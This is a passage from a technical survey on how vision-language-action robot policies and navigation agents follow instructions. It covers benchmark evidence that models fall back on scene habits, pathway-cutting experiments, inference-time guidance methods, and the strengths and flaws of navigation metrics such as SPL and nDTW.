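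Most of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. It has four suites of ten tasks, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. As Zhou, Xu and colleagues point out in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, with the objects shifted so slightly that the change is hard to see. All ten tasks in the Goal suite share one scene, while in the other three suites each scene is usually used for only one task.

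In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA without instructions and compared it with the same model trained with them. They also made this comparison on RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks.

| Test | Trained without instructions | Trained with instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 44.6% | 47.8% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| LIBERO Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
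| LIBERO Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

The 9.8% score on Goal is about what a robot arm would get by choosing one of the ten tasks at random. On the other sets of tasks, the picture alone is nearly enough to succeed.

Lian and colleagues explain this with a bound from information theory. Let v be what the cameras show, ℓ the instruction and a the action. The information that the action and the instruction share, beyond what the picture already provides, is

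I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v),

where H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction once one has seen the scene. If a scene only ever comes with one instruction, this uncertainty is 0 bits, and a network that ignores the text can fit the demonstrations perfectly. With ten equally likely instructions for one scene, it is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, and the network has to read the text to choose among them.

### Taking the instruction away

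A model trained with instructions can also be tested with the instructions blanked out. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this on LIBERO with the released versions of three VLAs.

| Model | With the instruction | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% |
| Pi-0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% |
| Pi-0 | 94.2% | 18.5% |

Pi-0.5's average of 51.7% combines 10.2% on Goal with 57 to 72% on the other three suites.

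In *Investigating the Role of Instruction Variety and Task Difficulty in Robotic Manipulation*, Parekh, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) replaced the words of instructions with random ones. On the easiest level of their benchmark, the success rate of one typical model fell from 82.7% to 56.7%, still far above chance. However, the instructions also included pictures of the objects, which were left in place, so the model still had some information about what to pick up.

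In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026), six trained models started moving the robot in every episode when the instruction was empty, and five often completed a task nobody had requested. Adding "if no task is given do not move" to the text didn't stop any of the six.

Such results don't quite show that these models ignore language. With no instruction, the best guess available is to do the scene's usual task. A model could make that guess when the text is blank and still follow the text when there is some. Conversely, Pi-0 loses most of its success without instructions, so it clearly uses them, yet it does badly when the request changes.

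### New requests in familiar scenes

Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF to test changed requests. It keeps LIBERO's scenes but assigns them 50 other tasks that the arm could carry out there. Some involve objects that were only background in training, and some involve objects that are new to the scene. The researchers ran each task 50 times and counted how often the gripper touched the requested object and how often the arm completed the request. They counted both for the scene's original task as well.

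| Model | Touched the requested object | Completed the request | Touched the usual object | Completed the usual task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| Pi-0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| Pi-0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 13.8% | 56.1% | 39.3% |

All four models completed the usual task far more often than the requested one, but these completion rates somewhat understate how well the models follow instructions. Pi-0.5 completed the usual task in nearly all the episodes where it touched the usual object, but completed the requested task in fewer than half of those where it touched the requested object. Some of the requested objects were probably hard for it to grasp, regardless of whether it understood the instruction.

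To see how much the familiar object influences where the arm goes, Fang and colleagues removed it from the scenes of the spatial tests and gave the same new instructions. Averaged over OpenVLA-OFT, Pi-0 and Pi-0.5, the arm touched the requested object in 64.4% of episodes, up from 39.0%, and succeeded in 40.0%, up from 20.0%. So in many of the failures, the arm could have done what the instruction asked but did the usual task instead.

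Two studies from October 2026 found the same pattern elsewhere. In *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), four newer models, including Pi-0.5, mostly kept handling the original object after the request changed. *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (2026) specifies its targets by location or relative size. Its policy succeeded 41.6% of the time in new test scenes, by the more lenient of two criteria, but only 16.1% of the time when the instruction changed in a scene from its training. A familiar scene can therefore be a harder test of instruction following than a new one. In one failure, the instruction specified the largest food item, but the arm went to a bag of chips that had been the target in training.

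### When a word stands for a movement

Results from April 2026 show that a model can respond to every word of an instruction and still not connect the words to what it sees. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a coffee-making task with a red object and a blue object, one above the other. In training, one layout came with the instructions "top" and "bottom", and another with "red" and "blue". The test gave each layout the other's instructions. The models had seen all the objects and places in training, so the movements were familiar. The table shows how often each model grasped the right object. Guessing would give 50%.

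| Model | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" | "Blue" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pi-0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |

GR00T-N1.6 was always right with the location words and almost always wrong with the colours. In training, the red object had been the lower one whenever the instruction mentioned a colour. The model had apparently learned "red" as "move down", so in the test, where the red object was at the top, it went to the blue one. Being-H0.5 did well on "top" and "red" but badly on the other two words, so it seems to have tended to choose the upper object whatever the instruction was.

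Pi-0.5 was right 55% of the time on average and often stopped early. The researchers suspect that the word "red" made the arm tend to move down, the sight of the red object made it tend to move up, and the two tendencies cancelled out. Later experiments on Pi-0.5 found the same kind of conflict.

GR00T-N1.6 also shows why one should look at the score for each word. Hardly any of its choices were guesses, even though its average over the four words, 52.5%, looks like guessing.

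### Moving the object

LIBERO-PRO changes LIBERO's tasks in several ways, including new positions, new requests, reworded instructions and objects with new colours or sizes. Zhou and colleagues found that models with success rates above 90% on the original tasks nearly collapsed when objects changed places. On the Goal suite, for example, Pi-0.5 kept a success rate of 38%, while OpenVLA and Pi-0 fell to zero. In one demonstration, the researchers put alphabet soup where the salad dressing belonged, and the arm picked up the soup when the instruction asked for salad dressing. (This is much like the arm in an earlier section that took the ketchup when there was no mustard.)

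Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised sequences of actions. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports tests showing that this can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers moved the target by only 10 centimetres, Pi-0.5 followed it. They then swapped two objects and also shifted them. In all nine trials, the arm adjusted its path to the shift but went towards the wrong object, the one that now stood roughly where the target used to be. An arm that replayed a fixed movement would have missed both objects. So the model uses its cameras to guide the arm to an object, but not to choose which object.

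Chen and colleagues compared what Pi-0.5 did in 381 altered episodes with the tasks it had learned. In 69% of the episodes, it did the scene's old task, another task from its training or a mixture of tasks. It followed the change at least approximately in 27%, and its movements had no recognisable aim in the other 4%. Some alterations were so mild that the old behaviour could still be right. Without those, familiar behaviour made up 87% of the remaining 291 episodes.

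### Which shortcut each model takes

Zhang, Li and colleagues compared six VLAs on both tests in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (November 2026) and examined the internals of one. They used five tasks from LIBERO's Object suite and recorded where the gripper first closed, because this shows where the arm was heading even if the grasp fails.

The first test swapped the positions of the requested object and another object. Five of the models closed the gripper at the requested object's old position in 796 of 800 episodes and never on the object. Pi-0.5 closed it at the old position in 121 of 200 episodes and on the moved object in 42.

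They then kept the scene the same but asked for a different object, choosing cases where the two shortcuts lead to different places. The table shows how many episodes had each outcome.

| Model | Usual task's place | Named object's old place | Named object | Elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| Pi-0 FAST | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
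| Pi-0 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| Pi-0.5 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly follow the scene. The three Pi models mostly respond to the new name but go to where that object stood in training. This fits the earlier result that Pi-0 does badly when the instruction is blank, while OpenVLA-OFT hardly needs one.

In some LIBERO-CF episodes, the behavior that Fang and colleagues attribute to the scene may instead come from the instruction. In LIBERO's Object suite, each task's target stands in one of only two places. If the newly named object's old place is also where the scene's usual target stands, an arm with an instruction shortcut will go there and touch the usual target.

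### Does the model still see the object?

Several things could explain why Pi-0.5 returns to an object's old place. It may no longer be able to locate the object from its name, it may locate the object but not use that information, or it may use the information while a stronger influence moves the arm elsewhere.

Zhang and colleagues first measured attention from the words naming an object to the image patches showing it. They moved nine objects to new places. Attention from an object's name to the moved object averaged 6.4 times the average for the whole image. When the instruction named a different object, attention to the same patches was only 1.3 times the image average, so it depended on the name. In Pi-0, attention to the moved object stayed below the image average even when the instruction named that object.

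The models already differed before they were trained on LIBERO. The general version of Pi-0.5 had this ability, as did the VLM that all three Pi models started from. Pi-0 and Pi-0 FAST had lost it during their general robot training.

High attention doesn't prove that the arm makes any use of the object's location. To test that, the researchers cut connections.

### Cutting the two pathways

The instruction can influence Pi-0.5's actions through two pathways. In the **grounding pathway**, the image tokens attend to the instruction's words, and the action tokens then attend to the image tokens. In the **direct pathway**, the action tokens attend to the words themselves. Zhang and colleagues blocked one pathway at a time by setting the attention along it to zero in every layer, without changing the image or the instruction.

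Each condition had 200 episodes, with the requested object moved. In two of the five tasks, it was moved to where another task's target used to be, so the arm could have gone there out of habit. The second column excludes those cases, so Pi-0.5 starts from 29 there instead of 42.

| Pathway cut | Gripper closed on the moved object | Gripper closed at the old place | Task completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
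| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Grounding | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

Cutting the grounding pathway eliminated every correct reach, so the model was using the information it carries to locate the object. Cutting the direct pathway more than doubled the correct reaches and halved the returns to the old place. Cutting both removed the extra correct reaches, so they depend on the grounding pathway. The same instruction therefore pulls the arm both towards the object, through the image, and towards the object's old place, through the direct pathway.

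Another experiment provided clearer evidence of what the direct route carries. In the orange juice task, the researchers gave the image tokens the correct instruction and the action tokens the instruction for a second object. In 16 of 50 episodes, the gripper closed where the second object had been. It never closed there when the action tokens received the correct instruction or none.

In the original scenes, Pi-0.5 hardly depends on the direct pathway, since it reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with that pathway cut. Training still leaves the pathway in place because the object in these scenes is in its original position, so both routes lead to the same spot and nothing penalises the shortcut.

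The cuts don't separate the two influences perfectly. The word tokens that feed into the action tokens already contain some information from the image, and the image may also draw the arm to a familiar place. The results also don't hold for every model. In Pi-0, neither cut produced any reaches to the moved object by the strict count, as would be expected if Pi-0 cannot locate the object.

### Strengthening the whole instruction

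Two methods try to correct these habits while the robot is running, without retraining the VLA. Fang and colleagues' **Counterfactual Action Guidance** (CAG) computes the actions twice, with the instruction and without it, and exaggerates the difference:

a_CAG = a_without + ω (a_with − a_without).

Setting ω = 1 gives the ordinary model, and a larger ω gives the instruction more weight. For example, suppose one number in the action represents sideways movement, with positive values to the right. The usual object is on the right and the requested one is on the left. The model outputs 1.0 without the instruction and 0.4 with it, so the instruction reduces the movement to the right but doesn't reverse it. At ω = 1.5 the result is 1.0 + 1.5 × (−0.6) = 0.1, which is still slightly to the right. At ω = 3 it is −0.8, so the arm moves left. Too large an ω makes the movements inaccurate. The researchers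 used 1.5 for the Pi models and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, which relies more heavily on the scene.

The actions generated without the instruction can come from the same model given blank text, or from a separate model trained on images alone. The table gives Pi-0.5's results on LIBERO-CF.

| Version | Touched the requested object | Completed the request | Completed the usual task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
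| No guidance | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| Guidance, same model with blank text | 40.5% | 16.8% | 43.5% |
| Guidance, separate image-only model | 46.3% | 21.7% | 36.2% |

Guidance suppresses the habit better than it produces the requested behaviour. With the separate model, the completion rate fell by 24.7 points for the usual task but rose by only 8.5 points for the requested one. In most episodes where guidance broke the habit, the arm completed neither task.

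Fang and colleagues also tried the method on a real robot arm with three identical cups in a row. They trained Pi-0.5 on 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle cup and one each for the left and right cups. Without guidance, the arm went for the middle cup in 8 of 10 trials when told to pick up the left one, and in 7 of 10 when told to pick up the right one. With guidance, these numbers fell to 7 and 5. Successes rose from 1 to 3 for the left cup and from 3 to 4 for the right one.

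More balanced training helped with the left cup at least as much as guidance did. With two demonstrations of that cup instead of one, the arm succeeded in 4 of 10 trials without guidance and 8 of 10 with guidance. For the right cup, a second demonstration made no clear difference on its own (2 of 10), but with guidance added, the arm succeeded in 5 of 10. Ten trials per setting are too few to tell whether balanced training or guidance works better.

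### Strengthening only the part that passes through the image

Zhang and colleagues object that CAG treats the instruction as a single influence. If the instruction pulls the arm both towards the object and towards its old place, exaggerating the total effect can make the error worse. Their method, **Pathway-Separated Guidance** (PSG), measures the two effects separately.

As described earlier, Pi-0.5 turns random numbers into movements in small steps, and at each step the network outputs a direction v. Write v[X ↛ Y] for the direction it outputs when tokens X cannot attend to tokens Y. PSG computes

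v_g = v − v[I ↛ N] and v_d = v − v[A ↛ ℓ],

where I stands for the main camera's image tokens, N for the words that name objects, A for the action tokens and ℓ for the whole instruction. So v_g is what the names contribute through the image, and v_d is what the instruction contributes directly. The network's output is then replaced by

ṽ = v + a · v_g − b · v_d.

Zhang and colleagues set a = 5 and b = 1. Setting b = 1 subtracts the whole direct effect, as if they had cut that pathway.

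A small calculation shows how the two methods can disagree. Let positive numbers point to the soup's new place and negative ones to its old place. Suppose the model outputs v = −0.3, so the arm is about to make the usual mistake. With the grounding pathway blocked the output would be −0.5, and with the direct pathway blocked it would be 0.1. Then v_g = 0.2 and v_d = −0.4, and PSG gives

ṽ = −0.3 + 5 × 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.1,

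which points to the soup. If the two effects simply add up, the model without any instruction would output −0.3 − 0.2 + 0.4 = −0.1. CAG with ω = 1.5 then gives

−0.1 + 1.5 × (−0.3 + 0.1) = −0.4,

which points to the old place even more strongly than before.

When the researchers moved the alphabet soup, plain Pi-0.5 reached it in 21 of 50 episodes, CAG in 5 and PSG in 42. With CAG, the gripper mostly closed on the butter, which was now where the soup had been. CAG did help with some other objects, such as the orange juice.

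The table compares the methods on Pi-0.5, using the version of CAG that needs no extra training. A reach means that the requested object was the first one the gripper closed on, or the first one it touched in tasks without a grasp.

| Test | Measure | Pi-0.5 | With CAG | With PSG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original LIBERO tasks | Success | 96.7% | 87.7% | 95.2% |
| Objects moved, Object suite | Reach | 22.0% | 26.6% | 52.6% |
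| Objects moved, Object suite | Success | 16.6% | 16.4% | 40.8% |
| Objects moved, three suites | Reach | 62.6% | 61.1% | 76.5% |
| Objects moved, three suites | Success | 31.7% | 29.6% | 44.7% |
| New requests, LIBERO-PRO | Success | 29.6% | 32.1% | 34.3% |
| New requests, LIBERO-CF | Reach | 17.7% | 24.7% | 30.9% |
| New requests, LIBERO-CF | Success | 12.3% | 17.9% | 18.2% |

The objection is well supported for moved objects, where CAG didn't help on average and PSG helped a lot. CAG also cost nine points on the original tasks. For new requests, which CAG was designed for, the case is much weaker. On LIBERO-CF, the two methods were practically tied on success, and CAG with a separate image-only model did slightly better than either (19.0%). (These LIBERO-CF scores leave out the long tasks, so they differ from those of Fang and colleagues.)

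PSG can only amplify grounding that the model already has. When the researchers swapped the barbecue sauce with another object, the sauce's name drew no particular attention to the sauce, and PSG added no successful reaches. PSG produced 6 reaches in 500 episodes when applied to Pi-0. Distance also limits PSG. In a test with objects moved more than 30 centimetres, PSG raised Pi-0.5's reach rate from 24% to 50%, compared with 81% when the researchers replaced v_g with a push in the true direction of the object.

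The choice of a and b might have inflated PSG's results, because some of the episodes used to choose them were also in the final test. But reaches still rose from 18.2% to 42.5% in 280 episodes that shared neither a task nor a starting position with the episodes used for that choice. All of these results come from simulations with one kind of arm.

### Training that makes both the words and the scene matter

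If a model has not learned to locate an object by name, guidance has no such ability to amplify, and the training has to change. Chen and colleagues argue that the demonstrations must include cases in which the same instruction requires different movements in different scenes. If "pick up the soup" always goes with the same movement, the model can succeed by memorizing that movement without learning to find the soup.

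They created such cases by mirroring LIBERO's scenes, sometimes shifting the objects too, and replaying the demonstrations with mirrored movements. They also trained on each scene and its counterpart in the same update. Pi-0.5's success rate with swapped objects rose from 36% to 59%. On a real arm, two models each learned from 400 demonstrations. At unfamiliar positions, the model trained on ordinary demonstrations succeeded in 3 out of 40 trials, and the model trained with the new method succeeded in 35 out of 40.

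Their first attempt, mirroring the Object scenes from front to back, lowered success on the *original* tasks from 94% to 24%. The mirrored scenes required different movements but looked much like the originals to the camera, so the model could no longer rely on the instruction alone and had no visible cue to use instead. Mirroring from left to right, or adding a shift, solved the problem.

This remedy counters the instruction shortcut by varying the scene while keeping the instruction fixed. Countering the scene shortcut calls for the reverse, giving several instructions for the same scene, as LIBERO's Goal suite does. Even this is not sufficient, since Pi-0.5 often responded to an altered request on Goal by doing one of the other nine tasks it had learned there.

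### When the usual place is a good guess

In these tabletop experiments, the requested object is mostly in view, so an arm that returns to the object's old place is ignoring something its camera shows. The results are therefore better evidence about grounding than about search.

The same habit can help an agent that has to search. If the kettle is out of sight, the counter where it usually stands is a sensible place to look first. The agent starts with a high belief that the kettle is there, as described in the section on search. The habit becomes a mistake when the agent sees the kettle on the table and still goes to the counter, or finds the counter empty and doesn't look elsewhere.

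A benchmark could test for this by moving the target to another room and recording what the agent does after it sees that the target's usual place is empty. The success rate alone would not be enough, because an agent might explore sensibly and still run out of steps.

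## How instruction following is measured

Most scores for instruction following are based on the path the agent took, the place where it stopped or the objects it touched. Each leaves something out, so an agent can do well on one score and badly on another in the same episode.

In the formulas below, a test has N episodes, indexed by i. The final distance d_i is the walking distance from the agent's last position to the nearest object or place that counts as the goal, and ρ is the radius the benchmark allows.

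### Reaching the target

The success rate is

SR = (1/N) Σ S_i,

where S_i is 1 if the agent stopped with d_i ≤ ρ, and 0 otherwise. It rewards ending up in the right place and ignores how the agent got there. Route-following benchmarks usually set ρ at 3 metres, which is wide enough for the agent to succeed from the wrong room. Yue, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial-VLN*, give the example of a robot told to stop in the kitchen that stops in the corridor next to it. The usual rule counts this as a success if the robot is close enough. In their tests with a real robot, they counted it as a failure.

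Even with a smaller radius ρ, the score may not show which object the agent chose. If two chairs are 1.5 metres apart and ρ is 1 metre, an agent standing midway between them counts as having reached both.

**Oracle success** drops the requirement to stop in the right place:

OSR = (1/N) Σ O_i,

where O_i is 1 if the agent came within ρ of the target at any point on its path. The name suggests an all-knowing helper who tells the agent when to stop. The gap between OSR and SR is the share of episodes in which the agent reached the target area but did not end there.

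An agent that wanders through every room will do well on oracle success without understanding anything. Training can also raise oracle success without making the agent more useful. In *GlanceNav*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) trained a navigation agent on recordings in which an expert program took over after the agent's mistakes. When the agent learned to copy every action in the recordings, its oracle success rose from 58.0% to 70.3%, but its success rate did not improve. The recordings included the agent's own mistakes and moments near the goal when the expert had overruled its decision to stop.

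### Taking a direct route

Success weighted by path length (SPL) is

SPL = (1/N) Σ S_i · ℓ_i / max(p_i, ℓ_i),

where ℓ_i is the length of the shortest path to the target and p_i is the distance the agent walked. If the shortest path is 10 metres and the agent walks 16, a success earns 10/16 = 0.625. A failure earns 0.

SPL is higher for shorter paths, but only someone with a map of the building knows the shortest one. An agent that looks into two empty bedrooms before finding the right chair gets a lower score, even if its search was sensible. Turning on the spot doesn't lower the score, because p_i measures only distance.

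SPL also combines how often an agent succeeds with how direct its successful walks are. An agent that succeeds half the time, always by the shortest path, scores 0.5, and so does one that succeeds 80% of the time but walks 16 metres to reach targets 10 metres away. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average directness of the successful walks, which is 1.0 for the first agent and 0.625 for the second.

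### Ending up close

Researchers often call the average final distance the navigation error:

NE = (1/N) Σ d_i.

Unlike the success rate, the average distance from the goal reflects how close a failed attempt came. In one test of GPT-6 Astra, the agent stopped 3.04 metres from the goal and failed by 4 centimetres. But a few very bad episodes can dominate the average. An agent that stops exactly at the goal nine times and 30 metres away once has an average error of 3.0 metres. Another that always stops 3.1 metres away has almost the same average error, but if success means stopping within 3 metres, the first agent succeeds 90% of the time and the second never does.

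### When the way matters too

None of these scores measures whether the agent took the route it was told to take. This matters for two collections of human-written route instructions. Room-to-Room (R2R), from 2018, has English instructions for routes through scans of real buildings. Room-across-Room (RxR), from 2020, has longer routes and more detailed instructions, in English, Hindi and Telugu. The agent jumps between fixed viewpoints in the original versions, but has to move in small steps in the continuous versions, R2R-CE and RxR-CE.

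*MATCH* (2026) points out that the routes in R2R-CE are shortest paths, while those in RxR-CE need not be. On a shortest path, an agent that simply heads for the destination also follows the described route, so success and SPL hardly distinguish following instructions from reaching the destination. When the route has a detour, SPL penalises an agent for following it. For example, if the described route is 12 metres long and the shortest path is 8 metres, an agent that follows the route perfectly gets an SPL of only 0.67.

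Researchers therefore needed a score that compares the agent's whole path with the described one. Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues proposed one in 2019, based on **dynamic time warping**, a method for aligning two sequences. Let R = (r₁, …, r_m) be points on the described route and Q = (q₁, …, q_n) points on the agent's path. The method pairs the points in order. Every point needs at least one partner, and the pairing may never go backwards. DTW(R, Q) is the smallest total distance between partners that any such pairing achieves. The normalised score is

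nDTW = exp( −DTW(R, Q) / (m · ρ) ).

It is 1 for a perfect match and approaches 0 as the paths move apart. SDTW multiplies it by success:

SDTW = S · nDTW,

so an agent that follows the route perfectly but stops outside the radius gets an SDTW of 0.

### Two agents at the same desk

Suppose a robot starts at the bottom left (^) of an open-plan room, where neighbouring dots are 1 metre apart.

```
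K  .  .  .  S
.  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .
^  .  .  .  D
```

The instruction is "walk up to the kitchen door (K), turn right and go to the sofa (S), then turn right again and stop at the desk (D)". With x running right and y running up, the described route goes from (0, 0) to K at (0, 4), S at (4, 4) and D at (4, 0). The speaker may have a good reason for this detour, such as a wet floor between the robot and the desk.

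The first agent turns a metre early and walks through (0, 0), (0, 3), (4, 3) and (4, 0). Pairing these points one to one with those on the reference path gives distances of 0, 1, 1 and 0, so DTW is 2. With m = 4 and ρ = 3, nDTW is exp(−2/12) = 0.85.

The second agent goes straight across the wet floor, from (0, 0) through (2, 0) to (4, 0). The best pairing matches the start with the start (distance 0), the kitchen door with the midpoint (4.47), the sofa with the desk (4) and the desk with itself (0). These distances add up to a DTW of 8.47, so nDTW is exp(−8.47/12) = 0.49.

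| Score | Agent that took the detour | Agent that went straight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success | 1 | 1 |
| Final distance | 0 m | 0 m |
| SPL | 4/10 = 0.40 | 4/4 = 1.00 |
| nDTW and SDTW | 0.85 | 0.49 |

Success and final distance cannot tell the two agents apart, and SPL prefers the one that ignored the route.

nDTW has problems of its own. It depends on how often the simulator records each path. If it records the first agent every metre but keeps only four points for the route, the same walk scores 0.34, because every extra point needs a partner and adds to the total. With both paths recorded every metre, the two agents score 0.88 and 0.44, so the comparison holds up as long as the spacing matches.

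nDTW also falls when an agent goes the wrong way and then corrects itself. *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an episode in which the agent had to go from a kitchen through a small living area to the bedroom on the left. It reached a bedroom, checked whether its route matched the instruction, returned to the kitchen and found the right way. It stopped 0.7 metres from the goal, but its nDTW was only 27.5% and its SPL 41.2%. An agent that moved at random in Yue and colleagues' tests had a higher average nDTW, 34.1%, although it succeeded only 2% of the time. So a careful agent can have a low nDTW, and a score in the thirties is not evidence that an agent followed its instructions.

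GPT-6 Astra followed the described route closely in most of its successes. The median nDTW for these successes was 90 to 91%, and about 9% of them scored below 50%.

For instructions like "find the chair beside the bed", there is no described route, so nDTW does not apply.

### Room-to-Room and Room-across-Room in autumn 2026

The highest scores found on the continuous versions come from GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model not trained specifically for navigation. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), the model first studied the training data and wrote notes on strategies, landmarks and when to stop. Dai and colleagues gave the model no such material. The table shows success rates in buildings that were not in the training data.

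| Agent | Episodes per benchmark | R2R-CE | RxR-CE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra with notes, ten times the usual steps | 100 | 88% | 90% |
| GPT-6 Astra with notes, usual steps | 100 | 80% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra without notes | 100 | 81.3% | not tested |
| GlanceNav | 1,839 and 3,669 | 71.9% | 73.6% |

GlanceNav is a much smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, trained only on these two benchmarks. Dao and colleagues list a few specialised systems that score slightly higher, including Efficient-VLN (73.2% and 75.6%) and a version of Qwen-RobotNav that uses several cameras (76.5% on RxR-CE). *PoseVLN* (2026) reports 64.6% and 62.0%.

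The gap between GPT-6 Astra and the specialised systems is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the general model was tested on only a small sample of the episodes. The name RxR-CE can also refer to different tests. GlanceNav's score covers the 3,669 English episodes, while *Verify then Steer* (2026) gives the size of the same split as 11,006 episodes in three languages. *PoseVLN* notes that the organisers retired the server for the official hidden test in January 2026, so teams can no longer submit to it. All these scores come from a public split, on which teams can compare settings before choosing which result to publish.

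Walking in small steps, as in the continuous version of R2R, is harder than jumping between viewpoints, as in the original. The method in *Robust Vision-Language Navigation with Awareness of Instruction-Execution Progress* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) succeeded 60% of the time on the continuous version and 77% on the original. On the original RxR, it had a success rate of 74.5% and an SDTW of 62.9%. Dividing the SDTW by the success rate gives 84%, the average nDTW of its successful attempts.

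GlanceNav's training shows why the difference between reaching a place and following a route matters. In the last stage, the team rewound the agent to the point where it had been closest to the goal and had an expert correct its next moves using the shortest path. This raised the success rate over ordinary reinforcement learning by 5.1 points on R2R-CE but only 1.2 on RxR-CE. Dao and colleagues suspect that on RxR-CE the expert sometimes taught the agent a shortcut when it was correctly taking a detour.

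### Several goals in order

If each episode has K goals and S_ij is 1 when the agent completes goal j of episode i, there are two obvious scores:

share of goals completed = (1/NK) Σ_i Σ_j S_ij

share of episodes completed = (1/N) Σ_i Π_j S_ij.

An agent that completes four of five goals scores 0.8 if the score is the fraction of goals completed, and 0 if the score requires all of them. The fraction is too generous when the goals depend on each other. If the agent has to fetch a key and then open a door, it gets credit for fetching the key even if it then loses the key, which is worth nothing to the user. The all-or-nothing score is too harsh when the goals are separate errands, because an agent that missed only the last one gets the same 0 as an agent that never moved.

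The share of goals an agent completes can be much higher than the share of episodes in which it completes every goal. PlaNaVid completed 42.8% of the goals in LangMap's five-goal episodes. If its chances were the same and independent for every goal, it would complete all five in 1.4% of episodes. In LangMap, the agent starts each goal from wherever it ended the last one, so an early mistake can make the next goal nearer or farther away. The average over all goals doesn't show this effect, but separate success rates for the first goal, the second and so on would.

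### Touching the requested object

The touches that Fang and colleagues counted on LIBERO-CF give a score that they call the grounding rate:

G = (1/N) Σ C_i,

where C_i is 1 if the gripper touches the requested object at any time, whether or not it completes the task. This gives credit for heading to the right thing, which a success rate would hide behind a failed grasp.

A gripper can touch an object by accident on its way to another one. On the spatial tasks in LIBERO-CF, Pi-0 touched the requested object in 70.9% of episodes and the scene's usual object in 37.1%. These add up to 108%, so it must have touched both in at least 8% of episodes. Zhang and colleagues avoided this double counting in their tests of the two pathways by counting only the first object that the gripper touched or closed on.

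### The same agent under different rules

In both InstanceNav and CoIN-Bench, an agent must find one described object in a scanned home. An InstanceNav search succeeds if the agent stops within 1 metre of the object after at most 1,000 steps, while CoIN-Bench requires it to stop within 25 centimetres after at most 500 steps. Jang and Kim scored the same InstanceNav searches under both rules.

| Agent | Success, 1 m and 1,000 steps | Success, 25 cm and 500 steps | SPL, 1 m and 1,000 steps | SPL, 25 cm and 500 steps |
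| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Context-Nav | 26.2% | 21.2% | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| PSL | 26.0% | 18.0% | 10.2% | 7.2% |
| UniGoal | 20.2% | 13.5% | 11.4% | 6.7% |
| VLFM | 14.9% | 9.5% | 9.3% | 5.7% |

Under the stricter rule, Context-Nav lost about a fifth of its successes and the other agents lost about a third of theirs. Context-Nav moved from last place to first by SPL. Because the rule changed both the radius and the step limit, it is unclear from the scores which change mattered more.

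An earlier paper reported a success rate of 16.5% and an SPL of 7.5% for PSL on InstanceNav. When Jang and Kim ran the official code with the standard radius and step limit, they got 26.0% and 10.2%. The old figures are close to PSL's scores under the strict rule (18.0% and 7.2%), so the earlier test may have used tighter settings, although nobody has confirmed this. Comparing a new agent's success rate with the old figure would have made its lead over PSL look 9.5 points larger.

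Similarly, in LangMap, the multi-goal success rate of an agent called 3D-Mem is either 30.1% or 36.8%, depending on the rule.

How an episode may end matters as well. Dai, Wu and Zhu (2026), in *How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?*, ran the model in a different control program on 50 of the R2R-CE episodes, with a limit of 100 steps. In this set-up, walking 10 metres takes 40 steps and turning right round takes 12, so the limit is tight. The results were as follows:

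| Rule | Episodes that count |
| --- | --- |
| Came within 3 m at any point | 31 of 50 (62%) |
| Was within 3 m when the episode ended | 26 of 50 (52%) |
| Was within 3 m and had decided to stop | 18 of 50 (36%) |

The published success rate of 52% includes eight episodes in which the agent happened to be close enough to the goal when its steps ran out. In one of them, it was 0.68 metres from the goal and still trying to move forward. The other study by Dai and colleagues allowed 500 steps, required the agent to stop by itself and found a success rate of 75.7% at the same level of reasoning effort. The control program, camera and sample of episodes also differed, so the step limit may not explain the whole gap.

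The highest possible score can be below 100%. *Compact Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments via On-Policy Training and Route-Bearing Output* (2026) reports that 99 of the 3,669 English episodes in RxR-CE have goals that the agent cannot reach on the simulator's floor map. Its agent, AlphaNav, succeeded in 40.8% of episodes when those 99 were counted as failures and 41.9% when they were excluded.

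### Controls that show whether language matters

A high score in a familiar scene may come from habit, as the LIBERO results showed. Four controls help to detect this.

One test is to replace the instruction with an empty text. Any success that remains shows what the agent can do from the scene alone. A drop in success is harder to interpret, because an empty text may be so unlike the training data that it disrupts the agent's movements, in which case the unfamiliar input causes part of the drop. Lian and colleagues avoided this problem by training a second network without any text, but this measures how much of the benchmark can be solved without instructions, not how much the original agent relies on them.

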